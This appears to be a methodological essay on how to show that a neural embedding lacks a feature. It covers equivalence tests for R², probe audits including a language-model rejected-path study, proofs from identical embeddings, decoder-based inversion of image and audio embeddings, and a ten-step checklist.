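A score that doesn't differ significantly from zero may come from a study too small to detect anything. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says that to claim an effect is negligible, researchers must first decide the smallest effect that would matter. They then use equivalence testing to check whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger.

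Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, worked out the test for R². Let $P^2$ be the R² that the best linear regression would reach with unlimited data, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest value of interest. An ordinary test asks whether the data contradict $P^2 = 0$. The equivalence test asks whether they contradict $P^2 \ge \Delta$. With $N$ examples, $K$ coordinates and an R² computed on the fitting data, the test statistic is

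$$F = \frac{R^2/K}{(1-R^2)/(N-K-1)} .$$

The p-value is the probability of an $F$ this small or smaller if $P^2$ were exactly $\Delta$. It is calculated from a noncentral F distribution with $K$ and $N-K-1$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality $N\Delta/(1-\Delta)$.

That version treats the inputs as fixed. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (Campbell, 2020) adapts it to inputs that vary at random, which is closer to how embeddings behave. With 1,250 examples and six inputs, an R² of 0.075 rules out a $P^2$ of 0.10 or more ($p = 0.027$). An R² of 0.085 does not, because its upper confidence limit is 0.107.

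Embeddings have many more than six coordinates, which weakens the test. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 recordings, the power formula in Campbell and Lakens implies only about a one-in-three chance of ruling out $\Delta = 0.1$, even if the embedding contains nothing about the feature. With 5,000 recordings, the test would almost certainly rule it out.

A confidence interval around a held-out R² cannot replace the test of Campbell and Lakens, because it describes the fitted probe rather than the best linear probe, which the test concerns. Suppose the best linear probe would reach an R² of 0.2, but researchers fit ordinary regression with 768 weights to 1,000 recordings. The expected held-out R² is about −2.5. On a large test set, the interval around this score would lie far below any $\Delta$, even though the embedding linearly encodes a fifth of the feature's variance.

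The test assumes ordinary regression with independent, normally distributed errors, so it doesn't cover ridge probes. Planted signals can be used there instead. If an audit detects a planted signal of strength $\Delta$ at least 95% of the time but doesn't detect the real feature, that rules out a signal of that strength and kind at the 5% level.

Researchers should choose the margin $\Delta$ before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data, so it calls them "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the data rule out, but not that the remaining effects are negligible. Where the bound was too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

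The number of independent examples matters as much as the margin. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a null result from 195 measurements on only 75 prompts. The smallest detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations, but it would be about 0.54 if measurements from the same prompt were fully redundant. The problem is worse in an audit with 414 recordings of ten dogs.

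### A failed probe and its follow-up

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) investigated whether a language model choosing between two paths represents the one it rejects. Each prompt described a small network of states with rewards at the ends, and the model, Gemma-4-31B-it, answered A or B. Given the model's internal vector just before the answer, a probe chose among six candidate labels for the second state on the rejected path.

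The prompts came in pairs that differed in the rejected path but had the same best answer, and the probe had to be right on both. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance and evaluated on the test data once. The probe got 2.0% of the 293 pairs right, compared with 2.8% expected from independent random guesses. A baseline that used only seven text features and the model's answer got 19.5% right.

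The follow-up found a fault in the probe. The probe compared the model's vector with a fixed vector for each label, computed outside the prompt. With these fixed vectors, it couldn't reliably identify even states on the chosen path that were printed in the prompt. Other linear probes could decode the model's choice from the same activations with 97 to 100% accuracy. The original failure was therefore not evidence about the rejected path.

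Sion next used the vectors that the model computes when it reads each label in context. The probe now identified the rejected state in about 69% of pairs, but this result was no more informative. Only two states were possible at that depth, so anyone who knows the chosen state can infer the rejected one. A control that made this inference was right in 82% of pairs.

In a redesigned task, the rejected path split into two branches, and the two prompts in a pair swapped which branch led to a reward. Sion verified that the label vectors were identical in both prompts, so a probe could detect the swap only from the vector before the answer. In the first attempt, the probe identified a state on the chosen path only 40% of the time. Sion had required at least 80% on this positive control, and so classified the result as inconclusive.

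With more data and a different layer, accuracy on that control rose to 88.6%, and the probe identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. It identified the continuation of the rejected path 52.1% of the time (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%, $p = 0.18$), compared with 50% for guessing.

This null result is much better evidence than the original one, because the probe had passed sensitivity tests. But those tests used strong signals, and the probe could have missed an advantage of two percentage points. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 prompt families would have only a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small, and decided not to run it. Starting from even odds, if that test had found no effect, there would still have been about a 40% chance that the effect was real.

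Accuracy also depended on the order of the prompt, rising to 70.3% when the swapped lines came before the labels, which allowed the label vectors to differ too. Information about the correct answer was always unlikely to be completely absent from the last vector, because that vector almost certainly determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the answer. Sion's null result therefore shows only what this probe could extract at one position.

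Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes the same restraint for experiments that edit a model's activations. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established" for the edit, site and outcome tested.

### Identical embeddings prove absence

A stronger argument doesn't depend on any particular probe. Let $E$ be the encoder and $z$ the feature. Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have different feature values but identical embeddings, $E(x) = E(x')$. A probe $g$ receives only the embedding, so

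$$g(E(x)) = g(E(x')).$$

If two inputs have the same embedding but different feature values, a probe makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong about at least one. If the two inputs are equally common and their values differ by $\delta$, no probe can have a mean squared error below $\delta^2/4$ on them.

One such pair proves only that the encoder loses one distinction. To prove that it loses the whole feature, researchers need a way to set the feature to any value in its range without changing the embedding. If they then choose the values at random for each recording, the embedding is independent of the feature and the best prediction is the mean. No probe, even one that decodes nonlinearly or step by step, can then achieve an R² above 0 except through chance differences in the test set. wav2vec 2.0 loses loudness in this way because volume normalisation gives a recording the same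 embedding at any volume.

Input formats can also discard information. VGGish, an older audio classifier, converts every recording to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second. Swapping the left and right channels therefore leaves its embedding unchanged, so no probe can recover from it which side an instrument was on. Resampling also removes sound above 8,000 Hz, except for traces that the filter lets through.

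The proof has several conditions:

- The embeddings must be exactly equal. If they differ by a distance $\varepsilon$, a linear probe with a weight vector of length $B$ can separate its predictions by up to $B\varepsilon$. Distinguishing 30 decibels across a distance of 0.001 would take weights of length 30,000. A ridge penalty would normally prevent this, but the information would still be there.
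- The comparison must use the same preprocessing as the audit. If a user skips the normalisation step, loudness may become recoverable.
- It must include everything the encoder outputs. The audio codec EnCodec, for example, outputs a separate scale value alongside its main code, so the main code could lose something that the full output keeps.
- The conclusion covers only the changes that researchers made, since natural recordings may contain correlated cues, such as vocal strain for loudness.

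Sion's redesigned task used the same proof. A decoder that received only the model's choice and the identical label vectors would have to give the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so it couldn't exceed 50% accuracy.

### Rebuilding the input from the embedding

Most encoders don't have such an invariance. Another approach is inversion, in which researchers train a decoder network to rebuild the whole input from the embedding. Because researchers don't have to list features in advance, inversion can reveal gaps that no handcrafted feature covers.

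*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared the image encoders SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden patches and match its own outputs for different views of an image. For each encoder, the researchers trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt pixels.

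They scored each rebuilt image by its similarity to the original in the embeddings of CLIP and of a larger SigLIP2 model. Images rebuilt from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals than those rebuilt from SigLIP at all four resolutions tested (p < 0.01 for each). This supports the claim that SigLIP2's extra training tasks help it preserve more of the image, although SigLIP2 also learned from multilingual text and SigLIP only from English. The p-values account for variation between images but not between training runs of the decoder.

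The scoring method can also miss errors. CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to photographs that differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right, so a decoder that moved the object to the wrong side could still score well. The researchers also rescaled every patch vector to length 1 before decoding, so the decoder could not use any information the encoder may have stored in the length.

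Squared error creates a further problem for handcrafted features, because a decoder trained with it learns to output the average of all inputs compatible with the embedding. Suppose an embedding specifies exactly how strong a pattern of stripes is, but not whether a given stripe is dark or light. The average of the two possibilities is plain grey. A texture measurement on the rebuilt image would show none, although a probe on the embedding could recover the strength of the stripes perfectly.

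### What a generative decoder adds

A generative decoder avoids this blur by producing one realistic possibility. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) used Stable Audio Open, a network that generates sound from text descriptions. They replaced its text input with embeddings and trained a separate copy for each type of embedding on 219,810 pieces of music with the vocals removed.

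The table shows results for five-second clips from 26,367 other tracks. Retrieval is the share of rebuilt clips that matched their own original more closely than any other original. Tag overlap is the share of ten automatically assigned musical tags that the original and rebuilt clips had in common. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the two clips in the generator's internal code.

| Embedding | Retrieval | Tag overlap | Similarity |
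|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| CLAP, one vector for the clip | 0.6% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2.4% | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | 9.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | 35.2% | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| EnCodec | 89.4% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 100% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Even VGGish's 0.4% is about 100 times what guessing would give, so its embeddings contain some information about the particular recording. But the rebuilt clips rarely match the right recording, though they share most of their tags with the originals. The generator has learned what music sounds like and fills in details the embedding doesn't specify. A listener could hear a clear melody and wrongly conclude that it came from the embedding.

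Invented detail can also make an embedding look worse than it is. Suppose the decoder fills in a feature by drawing at random from the values that the embedding allows, in the correct proportions. The true value and the invented value are then two independent draws from the same distribution, and their expected squared difference is twice the variance that the embedding leaves unexplained. If the best probe would score $R^2_{\text{best}}$, the feature measured in the rebuilt input scores

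$$R^2_{\text{rebuilt}} = 2R^2_{\text{best}} - 1 .$$

An embedding that determines half of a feature's variance would score 0. Researchers can correct for this by generating many versions from one embedding and averaging the feature over them. The spread between versions also shows which details the decoder makes up. But a feature that stays constant across versions may not be in the embedding either. For example, the decoder may always give jazz the same typical tempo.

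A poor reconstruction is ambiguous in the same way as a poor probe score, because the embedding may lack the information or the decoder may fail to recover it. The decoder can account for much of the failure. EnCodec's own decoder reached a similarity of 0.89, while the shared generator, which had the same information except for the scale value, reached only 0.47. Glytsos and McFee therefore treat success as evidence that the embedding retains information, and acknowledge that failure may come from the decoder.

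Comparisons within one encoder are easier to interpret. Retrieval fell from 35.2% to 9.4% when ConvNeXt's output was averaged over frequency. The averaged vectors contain no information that the full set lacks, so averaging either removed information about the recording or made that information harder for the decoder to use.

### Checks before claiming a true blind spot

The following order puts cheap checks, and those that can settle the question early, first.

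1. Test the measuring software on inputs with known feature values, since a pitch tracker built for speech may return noise for bats. Check that the feature varies enough in both the fitting data and the test data.
2. Trace the input through every preprocessing step, then compare the embeddings of inputs that differ only in the feature. If they are identical across the feature's whole range, absence is proved and no probe is needed.
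3. Decide what the claim covers: the layer, the pooling, the data and the smallest R² of interest. Count independent animals, speakers or prompts, not recordings.
4. Rule out a badly fitted probe. Solve the ridge regression exactly, choose the penalty on validation data and standardise the target, so that a choice such as hertz over semitones can't defeat the optimiser.
5. Run the same probe on the raw input or on an encoder known to keep the feature. If it fails there too, the result says little about the encoder under test.
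6. Plant signals at the smallest strength of interest and report the detection rate. Include at least one nonlinear code, and plant some signals before pooling.
7. Apply an equivalence test, or use the detection rate from the planted signals in the same way. If the data can't rule out the smallest R² of interest, report the result as inconclusive.
8. Try other layers, unpooled vectors, nonlinear probes and related targets, such as pitch relative to the speaker's median. Estimate a detection rate for each new probe, and confirm any success on fresh data, because many attempts will produce some successes by chance.
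9. Change only the feature in the input. If the model's output changes, the claim can apply at most to the layer and pooling that the audit used.
10. If every attempt fails and the detection rates are high, claim that the embedding lacks the feature in any form the tests could have detected, at the stated strength. Keep the unqualified claim of a true blind spot for cases where the encoder's design proves it.
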